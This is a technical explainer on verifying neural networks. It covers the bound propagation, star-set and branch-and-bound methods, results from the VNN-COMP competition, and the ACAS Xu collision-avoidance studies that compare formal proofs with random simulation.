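- With splitting, the first level consists of independent draws from the operating distribution. If Webb and his colleagues' method returns zero, those 10,000 draws support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, whatever the score looks like. The threshold of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ is not a bound of this kind.
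- With importance sampling, suppose that no situation has a weight above W. If n independent runs from a fixed proposal all pass, the upper bound is 3W/n. In the mixture for the spiked network, W is 2, so 900 clean runs give a bound of 0.0067, twice the bound from 900 plain runs. If the proposal leaves out part of the operating distribution, W is infinite and there is no bound.
- With a gradient attack, only the random starting points count. An attack that takes 50 steps from each of 1,000 random starts and finds nothing supports a bound of 3 in 1,000. The same 50,000 evaluations, spent on independent random inputs without a failure, would support 6 in 100,000.

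## Passing a whole set of inputs through a neural network

A search that finds no failure still leaves the untried inputs unchecked. Set-based methods cover every input by starting from a description of the whole set, such as "both variables lie between −1 and 1", and working out layer by layer which outputs are possible.

For a small network, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let

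z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The safety property is that the output y is at most 2.5. It holds because the largest possible output is 2, reached, for example, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. A tool has to prove the property without knowing this maximum in advance.

### Intervals

The method that needs the least computation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here z₁ and z₂ each run from −2 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ each run from 0 to 2, and y runs from 0 to 4. Since 4 is above 2.5, the method can't prove the property.

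The value 4 would require h₁ and h₂ to both equal 2 at the same time. But h₁ reaches 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where h₂ is zero. Intervals don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. More precise methods keep some of this dependence.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of the form

c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + ε_m g_m, with every ε between −1 and 1

Here c is the centre, and the vectors g₁ to g_m are called generators. The input square is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), so ε₁ = x₁ and ε₂ = x₂.

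Each layer first multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, which is called an affine step. This step maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For a weight matrix W and a vector of constants b, the new centre is Wc + b and the new generators are Wg₁, Wg₂ and so on. In the example, the possible pairs (z₁, z₂) are ε₁(1, 1) + ε₂(1, −1). They form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which has half the area of the square that intervals would give.

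The ReLU step is harder because it folds the set, and the folded set is usually not a zonotope. Suppose a unit's total z runs from l to u. If l is zero or more, the unit outputs z unchanged. If u is zero or less, the unit always outputs zero. If z can have either sign, the tool encloses the unit's graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). For z between −2 and 2, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1, and the tool writes the output as z/2 + ½ + ½ε, where ε is a new coefficient that can take any value between −1 and 1.

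Each of the two units gets its own new coefficient, so

y = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄ = ε₁ + 1 + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄

This runs from −1 to 3. The upper bound is tighter than the 4 from intervals because x₂ has cancelled out, but it is still above 2.5. The lower bound is looser than the 0 from intervals, so many tools compute both ranges and keep the tighter bound on each side.

### Star sets

A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its coefficients can satisfy any set of linear constraints:

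Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d }

Here v₁ to v_m are the basis vectors, and each row of the matrix C and vector d holds one constraint. As a star set, the input square has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and four constraints that keep α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. Two of the tools in the yearly competition, NNV and nnenum, use star sets, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used both to analyse ACAS Xu.

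The affine step works as before. It changes the centre and the basis vectors, and the constraints stay the same.

For the ReLU step, a tool can cut the star in two along z = 0. On one side it adds the constraint z ≥ 0 and leaves the unit's output equal to z. On the other side it adds z ≤ 0 and sets the output to zero. Both pieces are stars again, so the step is exact. Cutting for both units produces four stars:

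| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Constraints added | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finding the largest y in each star is a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), which standard software solves quickly. The largest y in every star is below 2.5, which proves the property.

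If a property fails, exact star sets also give every input that violates it. Every star still uses the original input coefficients, so a tool can add the constraint "y is above the limit" and read off the inputs that satisfy it. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples this way. Suppose the limit in the example were 1.5. The inputs that break it would fill an area of 0.5625 in a square of area 4, so if all inputs were equally likely, the failure probability would be exactly 14.0625%. For a network small enough to enumerate, an exact method can therefore also give the failure probability.

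A tool can avoid cutting by treating the output h as a new coefficient with three constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These enclose the unit's graph in a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. With z between −2 and 2, the upper edge is h ≤ z/2 + 1, and

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound of 3 exceeds the true maximum of 2 because each triangle covers only one unit. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both units output 1, but their triangles allow 1.5 each.

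### Linear bound propagation

The most successful tools leave out the set and keep only linear bounds on the output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the method behind α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition in 2025 and 2026. To find an upper bound for the small network, it works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the output, y = h₁ + h₂.
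2. Replace each unit's output with a line above it. This gives y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1).
3. Replace z₁ and z₂ with their formulas in the previous layer. This gives y ≤ x₁ + 2.
4. With more layers, repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain. Then take the largest value over the input box, which is 3 here.

If a unit's output has a negative weight, step 2 uses a line below the unit instead. For a unit that can switch, the line h ≥ αz is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the choice of slope can change the bound a lot. For a lower bound on y, setting α to 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. Setting α to 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the exact minimum. The original method, CROWN, fixes the slopes by a simple rule, while α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

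Before it can draw the lines in step 2, the tool needs the range of every unit's total, from l to u. It gets these ranges by running the same backward procedure for each hidden unit, starting with the first layer. Later ranges depend on earlier ones, so errors build up with depth. Suppose the small network had another unit, max(0, y − 2.5). With the exact bound of 2, the tool could replace this unit with zero, but with the bound of 3 it would have to allow for the unit switching on and enclose it in a triangle.

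Each backward pass takes about as long as the pass that computes gradients in training, and a graphics processor can run thousands at once. The same method works for any operation that the tool can enclose between two linear functions, including multiplication, sines and the softmax layers in transformers.

Backward propagation also avoids the loose bounds that intervals gave for the spiked network in the first section on inputs from 4 to 10. All three units are active on those inputs, so no relaxation is necessary. The terms add up to (100 − 200 + 100)x − 346 + 694 − 348, which is zero, whereas bounding the three terms separately gave a range from −1,200 to 1,200.

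For the two-input network, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bounds on y | Proves y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | no |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | no |
| Star set with triangles | 0 to 3 | no |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | 0 to 3 | no |
| Exact star sets | 0 to 2 | yes |

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound can get the exact answer without splitting every unit in advance. It starts with a bound on the whole problem that is quick to compute. If that bound isn't good enough, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part, then splits further only the parts that are still undecided.

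For the small network, the bound on the whole problem is 3, so the tool splits on unit 1. If unit 1 is inactive, y is at most z₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so that case is finished. If unit 1 is active, the bound is still 3, so the tool splits on unit 2. Both cases then have a maximum of 2, which completes the proof. The proof takes three final cases, while exact star sets needed four. The difference can be much greater in larger networks, because a single bound can settle every combination of active and inactive states for the units that the tool hasn't split yet.

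Splitting on units is complete for ReLU networks because, once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a single linear formula, and a linear program gives its exact maximum.

The alternative is to cut the input box into smaller boxes. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges, so fewer units can switch and the triangles of the others shrink. Li and colleagues describe a common rule for choosing which variable to cut: multiply the size of each variable's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of its range, and cut the variable with the largest result. In the example, the bound x₁ + 2 doesn't depend on x₂, so the tool cuts x₁. Two cuts are enough:

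| Range of x₁ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

The number of cuts depends on how close the property is to failing. With a limit of 2.01 instead of 2.5, the same rule needs eight cuts and nine boxes. With a limit of exactly 2, the property still holds, but cutting boxes never proves it. In any box that includes the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, unit 2 can still switch, and its triangle adds a little to the bound however small the box is. Splitting on units needs the same three cases for all of these limits.

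α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches with a search for counterexamples. It first runs a gradient attack from many starting points and stops if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it tries one round of bound propagation. If that fails, it starts branch and bound, with further attacks inside the smaller boxes. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at a time. Other tools add methods from logic solvers. NeuralSAT, for example, records combinations of active and inactive units that cannot lead to a violation, so it doesn't have to examine them again elsewhere.

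### A failure region one-millionth wide

The next network is like the spiked one, but its spike is much narrower. It has a single input x from 0 to 1 and three units:

f(x) = 2,000,000 · [max(0, x − a) − 2·max(0, x − a − d) + max(0, x − a − 2d)], with d = 0.0000005

The output is zero up to x = a, rises to 1 at a + d, returns to zero at a + 2d and stays there. Suppose the safety property is that the output is never positive. The property fails on an interval of width 2d, or one in a million inputs.

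A test of 100,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of missing this interval, and about 3 million are needed for a 95% chance of hitting it. A gradient attack does no better from most starting points, because the output is flat outside the interval.

An exact set method has four cases to check. Three units have eight combinations of active and inactive, but only four can occur, because unit 2 can't be active unless unit 1 is, and unit 3 can't be active unless unit 2 is:

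| Range of x | Active units | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to a | none | 0 | 0 |
| a to a + d | 1 | 2,000,000(x − a) | 1 |
| a + d to a + 2d | 1 and 2 | 2,000,000(a + 2d − x) | 1 |
| a + 2d to 1 | all three | 0 | 0 |

The second row gives a counterexample, x = a + d. If the spike were a thousand times narrower, random testing would need a thousand times as many runs, while the table would still have four rows. The number of cases depends on the units and the input range, and the width of the failure region doesn't appear in the calculation. (At extreme widths, the computer's rounding becomes a problem for both methods.)

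With relaxation alone, the best linear upper bound over the whole range is about 1,000,000 when a is 0.5, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting on units improves the bound only if the tool also uses what each case assumes. In the third row, the formula 2,000,000(a + 2d − x) is about 1,000,000 at x = 0, which lies outside that case. The case assumes that x − a − d is at least zero, so adding any positive multiple of x − a − d to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. Adding 2,000,000 times this quantity cancels x and leaves 2,000,000·d, which is exactly 1. The β in β-CROWN stands for these multipliers, which the program adjusts along with the slopes.

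Cutting the input range also works, but it takes a little more work when the spike is narrower. Any box entirely to the left or right of the spike gives exactly zero, so each round of halving leaves only one or two undecided boxes. It takes about 20 rounds to narrow the range to one-millionth of its original width, and about 40 to reach one-trillionth. With several inputs, the failure region can be a thin sheet that stretches across the whole space, and the tool may have to cut a very large number of boxes along it.

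### The number of cases

With n units that can switch, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of them can't occur when the network has few inputs. For a single hidden layer with n units and k inputs, the number of linear pieces is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Both networks in the tables above reach this limit, with 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pieces for two units and two inputs, and 1 + 3 = 4 for three units and one input. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network, with 50 units and five inputs, can have up to 2.4 million pieces, and each later layer can cut them further. When a layer has at least as many inputs as units, all 2ⁿ combinations can occur.

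Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given property is NP-complete. Given a list of the active and inactive units for a counterexample, a computer can check it quickly with a linear program. But a method that solved every such problem quickly would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2021) later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

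One of the competition's benchmarks shows where the difficulty comes from. Its problems encode 3-SAT puzzles, in which every clause lists three conditions and at least one must be true, such as "p or q or not r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. This clause fails only when p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, and the unit max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 in exactly that case. Another pair of units computes max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the property can exclude fractional values. A counterexample to the property is then a solution to the puzzle, so proving the property proves that the puzzle has no solution.

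These problems are also an extreme case of a small failure region. The counterexamples are isolated corners of the input space with no volume, so a uniformly random input has zero probability of being one. Attacks can still find them because they often push variables to the ends of their ranges.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each.

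### The yearly competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) measures how the tools perform in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes rules that the organisers kept in 2026, including 10 points for a correct verdict and a 150-point penalty for a wrong one. Each problem has its own time limit, and the limits for one benchmark generally add up to no more than six hours. All teams use rented computers of equal cost. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which prevents benchmarks with many problems from dominating the total.

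In 2025, seven tools completed the main track, which had 16 benchmarks and 2,699 problems. The top three were:

- α,β-CROWN, which solved 2,575 problems, or 95%.
- NeuralSAT, which solved 2,437, or 90%.
- PyRAT, a tool based on zonotopes from the French research institute CEA-List, which solved 2,092, or 78%.

The 2026 edition took place in Lisbon in July, with 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

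The winner solved a slightly smaller share of the problems than in 2025 because the main track became harder. On the 16 benchmarks used in both years, α,β-CROWN's share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%, although many of the individual problems changed. It solved 83% of the problems on the eight additional benchmarks.

ACAS Xu is now one of the easy benchmarks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and PyRAT proved each of the first 46 in under three seconds.

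SuperSimple tries an attack and then bound propagation without any splitting, so comparing it with other tools shows how much branch and bound contributes. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while the best tools with branch and bound proved all 139. On a benchmark of networks that classify sentences, SuperSimple proved 161 of 418.

### Size and difficulty

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants) and about 150,000 inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 problems. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, however:

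| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

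The vision transformers have almost 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. This is partly because the benchmark's designers removed problems that simple bound propagation could already prove, as they did for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. Transformers also multiply computed values together, and these products need looser relaxations than ReLU units do. Another tool, ACT, answered "holds" for all 200 transformer problems, and no other tool found a counterexample. But the designers had also removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they caution that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound tool.

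The VGG-16 problems are to determine whether small changes to one image can change its classification. Some problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all of them. When the input set is tiny, few units can switch between active and inactive, and the rest of the network is linear. The same is true of the two-input network if x₁ runs only from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4. Both units are then always active, so the output is exactly 2x₁ and one pass of linear bounds gives the true maximum.

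Larger input sets are feasible only for much smaller networks. The cersyve benchmark requires a property to hold throughout a bounded state space with two to six variables. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and three tools solved all 12 of its problems in 2026.

A network can take a lot of computation to verify because of its structure, even when it computes a simple function. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more units that can switch, without changing its outputs. For example, if a unit's total z always lies between 1 and 3, the unit is always active and needs no relaxation. But z also equals 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z), and both units in this expression can switch. Random testing would take the same number of runs on both versions of the network. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the ReluSplitter problems, and in 2026 it solved all 120 problems in a smaller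 selection.

Width can have a similar effect. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 problems for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, spending about 35 days of computing on them without producing an answer. For one training setting on CIFAR-10 images, widening the network raised the timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3%. For another setting, with larger changes to the images, the rate stayed at 1.3%.

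## Network and aircraft together: ACAS Xu by sets and by simulation

In the competition that Ladner and colleagues report, each ACAS Xu problem concerns a single advisory, but an encounter between two aircraft involves several dozen. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, a tool has to propagate a set of situations through the network and the aircraft's motion in turn, repeating until the intruder has passed.

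### One cycle of the closed loop

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues treat each aircraft as a point that moves at constant speed and height. An aircraft with speed v, heading ψ and turn rate u changes its position (x, y) at the rates v·cos ψ and v·sin ψ, and its heading at the rate u. The intruder flies straight, so its turn rate is zero. The ownship's turn rate comes from the latest advisory, which the system updates every two seconds.

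A set-based tool repeats the following cycle:

1. Start with a set of possible positions and headings, together with the advisory in force.
2. Compute a set that contains every position and heading the aircraft can have two seconds later. If any two positions in it are less than 500 ft apart, stop, because the proof has failed.
3. Convert this set into the quantities that the network reads: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds.
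4. Pass the result through the network that belongs to the advisory in force. This gives a set of possible values for the five scores.
5. Find every advisory whose score could be the lowest. For each one, return to step 1 with the states that could have produced it.

The encounter is safe if every branch reaches the end without stopping at step 2. Besides the network, the tool has to handle sines and cosines in step 2 and a square root and an arctangent in step 3, so it over-approximates in several places in each cycle.

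### How errors grow

The set at the end of one cycle is the starting set for the next, so any excess carries over. Suppose a car is within 1 ft of the centre of its lane, and every second a network outputs a correction of minus half the car's offset. The true offset halves each second and is at most 0.001 ft after ten seconds. A tool that tracks the offset and the correction as separate intervals adds a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 to an offset between −1 and 1, and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. This range grows by half every second and reaches 58 ft either way after ten seconds.

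Better tools express the correction in terms of the offset, which removes the error in this example. They can still lose the links between variables when they simplify the set between cycles. In the ownship's frame, a strong turn rotates the intruder's possible positions by 3 degrees per second. If these positions form a square and the tool draws a new upright box around them every second, the box's sides grow by about 5% each time. After a 60-second turn, the box is about 20 times as wide as the true set, which has rotated without growing.

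Approximating curved functions adds further errors, which can grow very suddenly. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, ran the same analysis twice on an oscillator with a smooth switch in its damping. One version replaced the curved functions with Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate at the centre of the set, and the other used Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole set. The Taylor version's set was 2.7 times as large as the Chebyshev version's at step 17 of 100, 7.8 times as large at step 20 and 30 times as large at step 21, after which its computation broke down. The Chebyshev version completed all 100 steps and proved the property, which all 50,000 simulated trajectories also satisfied. The Taylor version's "unknown" result therefore came entirely from its own errors.

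### Cutting the starting set

Cutting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces these errors. In the car example, a piece's half-width grows from r to 58r in ten seconds, while its midpoint moves towards zero as it should, so cutting the original range into 58 pieces is enough to prove that the car is within 1 ft of the centre after ten seconds. Proving the same after 20 seconds takes 3,326 pieces. If four variables behaved this way, the ten-second proof would take 58⁴ pieces, or about 11 million.

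For a collision avoidance system, smaller pieces of the starting set also produce fewer branches. In one of the encounters that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues studied, the ownship catches up with a slower intruder straight ahead. It passes on the left if it starts more than about 2,000 ft to the left of the intruder's path, and on the right otherwise. A starting set that includes both cases splits into two streams, while a piece that lies entirely on one side of that boundary produces only one.

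### Why some cases stay open

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), an earlier interval-based study of ACAS Xu, points out that closed-loop safety is undecidable when the machine's motion is nonlinear, regardless of the controller, and that this applies to ACAS Xu. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time.

Without a time limit, the problem remains difficult even when the motion is linear. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for ReLU networks with only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, even when the controlled system is trivial, the weights are integers and there is only one starting state. This is because a ReLU network that receives its own last output as input can run a computer program step by step, and no method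 can decide for every program whether it will stop.

If the number of steps is fixed and the motion is linear, a tool can chain copies of the network into one large ReLU network and apply the complete methods from the previous section. ACAS Xu encounters end after a few minutes, but the conversion to distances and angles isn't linear. A sound tool can still prove particular encounters safe. Because the problem is undecidable, however, every such tool will leave some encounters at "unknown", no matter how much computing time it has.

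### Ten encounters

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues constructed ten encounters in which both aircraft are at the same height and on course to collide unless the ownship turns. They chose the intruder's speed and direction with a Latin hypercube and worked out the ownship speed and relative heading that would lead to a collision:

| Intruder's position at the start | Distance (ft) | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) |
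|---|---|---|---|
| Directly left | 43,736 | 955 | 1,050 |
| Directly behind | 43,736 | 463 | 900 |
| Behind, to the right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 |
| Behind, to the left | 43,736 | 205 | 600 |
| Ahead, to the left | 43,736 | 362 | 300 |
| Directly right | 43,736 | 609 | 750 |
| Ahead, to the right | 87,472 | 1,146 | 1,145 |
| Ahead, to the right | 43,736 | 636 | 450 |
| Directly ahead, same direction | 43,736 | 497 | 60 |
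| Directly ahead, head-on | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

In all but the last, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules normally keep opposing traffic at least 1,000 ft apart in height.

They then let the ownship start anywhere within 5,000 ft of its nominal position in one direction and 200 ft in the other, but kept the speeds, the headings and the intruder's position exact. When the two aircraft are at the same height, only five of the 45 networks are needed, one for each previous advisory.

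Switching between these networks can make the number of sets grow very quickly. Suppose two advisories are possible for every set at every step. If the tool doesn't record which advisory belongs to which set, it has to combine every set with every advisory. By the tenth step it has 781,250 sets, many of them impossible, such as a left turn ordered in a state that only produces right turns. Pairing each set with its own advisory reduces this to 512. The number still doubles at every step, so the analysis also depends on most sets having only one possible advisory.

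The star-set tools NNV and nnenum both verified all ten encounters. The ownship generally turned away from the side the intruder came from and stayed much more than 500 ft away. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the earlier interval method could verify only 75% of the area when the intruder approached from the side.

On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. Much of the difference arises because NNV splits the starting set in advance, while nnenum splits a set only when necessary.

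The tools also handle the aircraft's motion differently. NNV encloses the solutions of the nonlinear equations of motion, while nnenum simulates the motion numerically inside each set and replaces the equations with a local linear approximation. The published description gives no bound on the approximation's error, so strictly speaking, nnenum's result is a proof about the approximated motion. The sets it produced do closely resemble the simulated trajectories.

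Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also ran 1,000 random simulations of each encounter with both tools. In eight encounters, the tools' final positions differed by less than 1 ft. When the intruder was directly behind, they differed sideways by an average of 243 ft and a maximum of about 1,100 ft. In the head-on encounter, the average was 72 ft and the maximum 271 ft. At one step in each of these two encounters, the tools selected different advisories for some of the same states.

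Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that different equation solvers or small differences in the aircraft model could explain the discrepancies in these two encounters. These are also the only encounters in which one of the network's angle inputs starts at 180 degrees, where the input jumps between +180 and −180, so a tiny numerical difference could flip its sign. The verdicts agree because the aircraft stay far apart. In a closer encounter, a difference of 1,100 ft could decide whether they collide.

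### The same computing time spent on simulation

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the computing time of their proofs with that of simulation. Nnenum took as long as 0.13 simulations per square foot of the starting set, and NNV took as long as 114. The starting set measures 10,000 by 400 ft, or 4 million square feet, so nnenum's time equals that of 520,000 simulations per encounter and NNV's equals that of 456 million.

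If 520,000 random starts all stayed safe, the 3/n bound would put the failure probability below 5.8 in a million at 95% confidence. That corresponds to at most 23 of the 4 million square feet. With 456 million safe runs, the limit would be about 4 square inches.

The proof rules out even those patches, whatever the distribution of starting positions within the set. With nnenum, it takes no more computation than the simulations would. With NNV, an assessor might reasonably prefer the simulations, because they give such a tight bound and would be much easier to repeat after retraining.

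However, both the proofs and the simulations would cover only a thin slice of the possible encounters. An encounter at equal height has five continuous variables: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for speed. Only the position varies in these sets. Each set therefore has zero volume in the full five-variable space, so a randomly drawn encounter has zero probability of landing in any of them.

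### Searching backward from collisions

Bak and Tran, who also worked on the study of the ten encounters, tried to cover the whole operating range. Working forward from every possible start would have taken a huge number of sets, so they worked backward from the collisions, which all fit inside a circle 1,000 ft across.

They also avoided passing sets through the networks. Their version of the system rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings in a preprocessing step before passing them to the network. All states that round to the same values then produce the same advisory, so one run of the network is enough to find it. The method therefore works for a network of any size or type.

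The search works as follows:

1. Place the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divide all collisions into cells. With positions rounded to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 4 cells for position, 11 for ownship speed, 12 for intruder speed and 240 for heading. Five possible last advisories and two cases for altitude (level or changing) bring the total to 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200.
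2. For each cell, run the aircraft's motion backward by one second. This step is exact because, during a constant turn, the motion is linear in the position and velocity components.
3. List the rounded states that the resulting set touches and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the system would really have ordered the turn assumed in step 2.
4. If a remaining state is more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, where the system switches on, the search has found a path from a legitimate start to a collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 until no states remain.

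A path found this way is a failure of the rounded system but may not be a failure of the original system, so Bak and Tran took a starting point from the middle of the set and replayed the encounter on the original networks. If the aircraft stayed apart, they would halve the rounding steps and search again. They proved that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real counterexample.

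With the initial coarse rounding, real collisions usually appeared in less than a minute. In the encounter where the system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path, the ownship flies at 114 ft per second and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft per second. The system orders a weak right turn when the aircraft are about 54,500 ft apart, and after 54 seconds of turning they are 254 ft apart.

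Another collision takes 159 seconds to develop. About 17 seconds before the end, the direction to the intruder passes 180 degrees, so the network's input jumps from −180 to +180 and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

### A hundred batches of random encounters

Bak and Tran then checked what random simulation would have found under the same ideal assumptions. They drew speeds, directions and headings uniformly from the full operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in level flight and another 100 batches with changing altitude. The results, with speeds in ft per second, were:

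| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Average ownship speed in these collisions | 133 | 175 |
| Fastest ownship in any of them | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision from the backward search | 882 | 964 |

Random simulation works well for finding a failure in level flight. About one run in 88,000 ends in a collision. Each run takes roughly a millisecond of network time, so a single processor would find a collision in about a minute and a half. The backward search took up to a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

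Simulation does much worse when altitude changes. The average of 0.07 collisions per batch amounts to seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none, which matches the Poisson probability of e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.93. A team that ran one such batch would most likely report a failure probability below 2 in a million. That would be correct, because the true figure is about 1 in 21 million, but the team would have no example of a failure to investigate.

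The difference comes mostly from timing. To collide, the aircraft must reach the same height while they are within 500 ft of each other horizontally. Bak and Tran drew the time until the loss of vertical separation from a range of 135 seconds. If only one of those seconds leads to a collision, the average falls from 17.07 to about 0.13, which is close to what they observed.

The methods also found different failures. Nearly all the random collisions involved a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder, with an average intruder speed of 998 ft per second in level flight. Bak and Tran reported a minimum intruder speed of 928 ft per second in these collisions, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder at 390. The 928 figure is doubtful, because the reported standard deviation of 147.5 would then require some intruders to exceed the limit of 1,200 ft per second. An engineer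 who saw only the random failures might conclude that a fast ownship is safe, but the collision with the ownship at 964 ft per second disproves this.

### Why the studies don't contradict each other

One study proved ten encounters safe and the other found collisions with the same networks. The two cover different encounters:

| | Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situations | ten encounters, with a small range of ownship positions | every approach from beyond 60,760 ft |
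| Speeds | fixed in each encounter | ownship 100–1,200 ft/s, intruder 0–1,200 ft/s |
| Height | equal | equal or converging |
| Time between advisories | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Result | all ten safe | collisions, usually within a minute |

None of the ten encounters has the combination of speeds found in most of the random failures. The closest is the encounter with the intruder directly behind, where the ownship flies at 463 ft per second and the intruder at 900. In the random level-flight collisions, the fastest ownship flew at 452 ft per second and the slowest intruder reportedly flew at 928.

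The closed loops also differ in how often they update the advisory. A collision that happens with updates every second might not happen with updates every two seconds, and a safety proof for one system doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### What the 32-minute proof covers

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran repeated the analysis with the ownship's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second. They rounded positions to 250 ft and speeds to 50 ft per second. This time the search checked 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision, which amounts to a proof that none exists under these conditions.

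The proof covers all approach angles, all intruder speeds and both altitude cases, far more than the ten encounters did. But it covers only the top 18% of the ownship's speed range, from 1,000 ft per second. That is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, so few unmanned aircraft would benefit. Between 950 and 1,000 ft per second, the rounded system was unsafe, and the collision at 964 showed that the original system was too.

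The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs. The original networks could order a different turn somewhere inside a cell. Manufacturers could build the rounding step into the aircraft so that the proof covers the system that flies. Bak and Tran suggest that this might appeal to certifiers, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, and rounding usually reduces performance only slightly.

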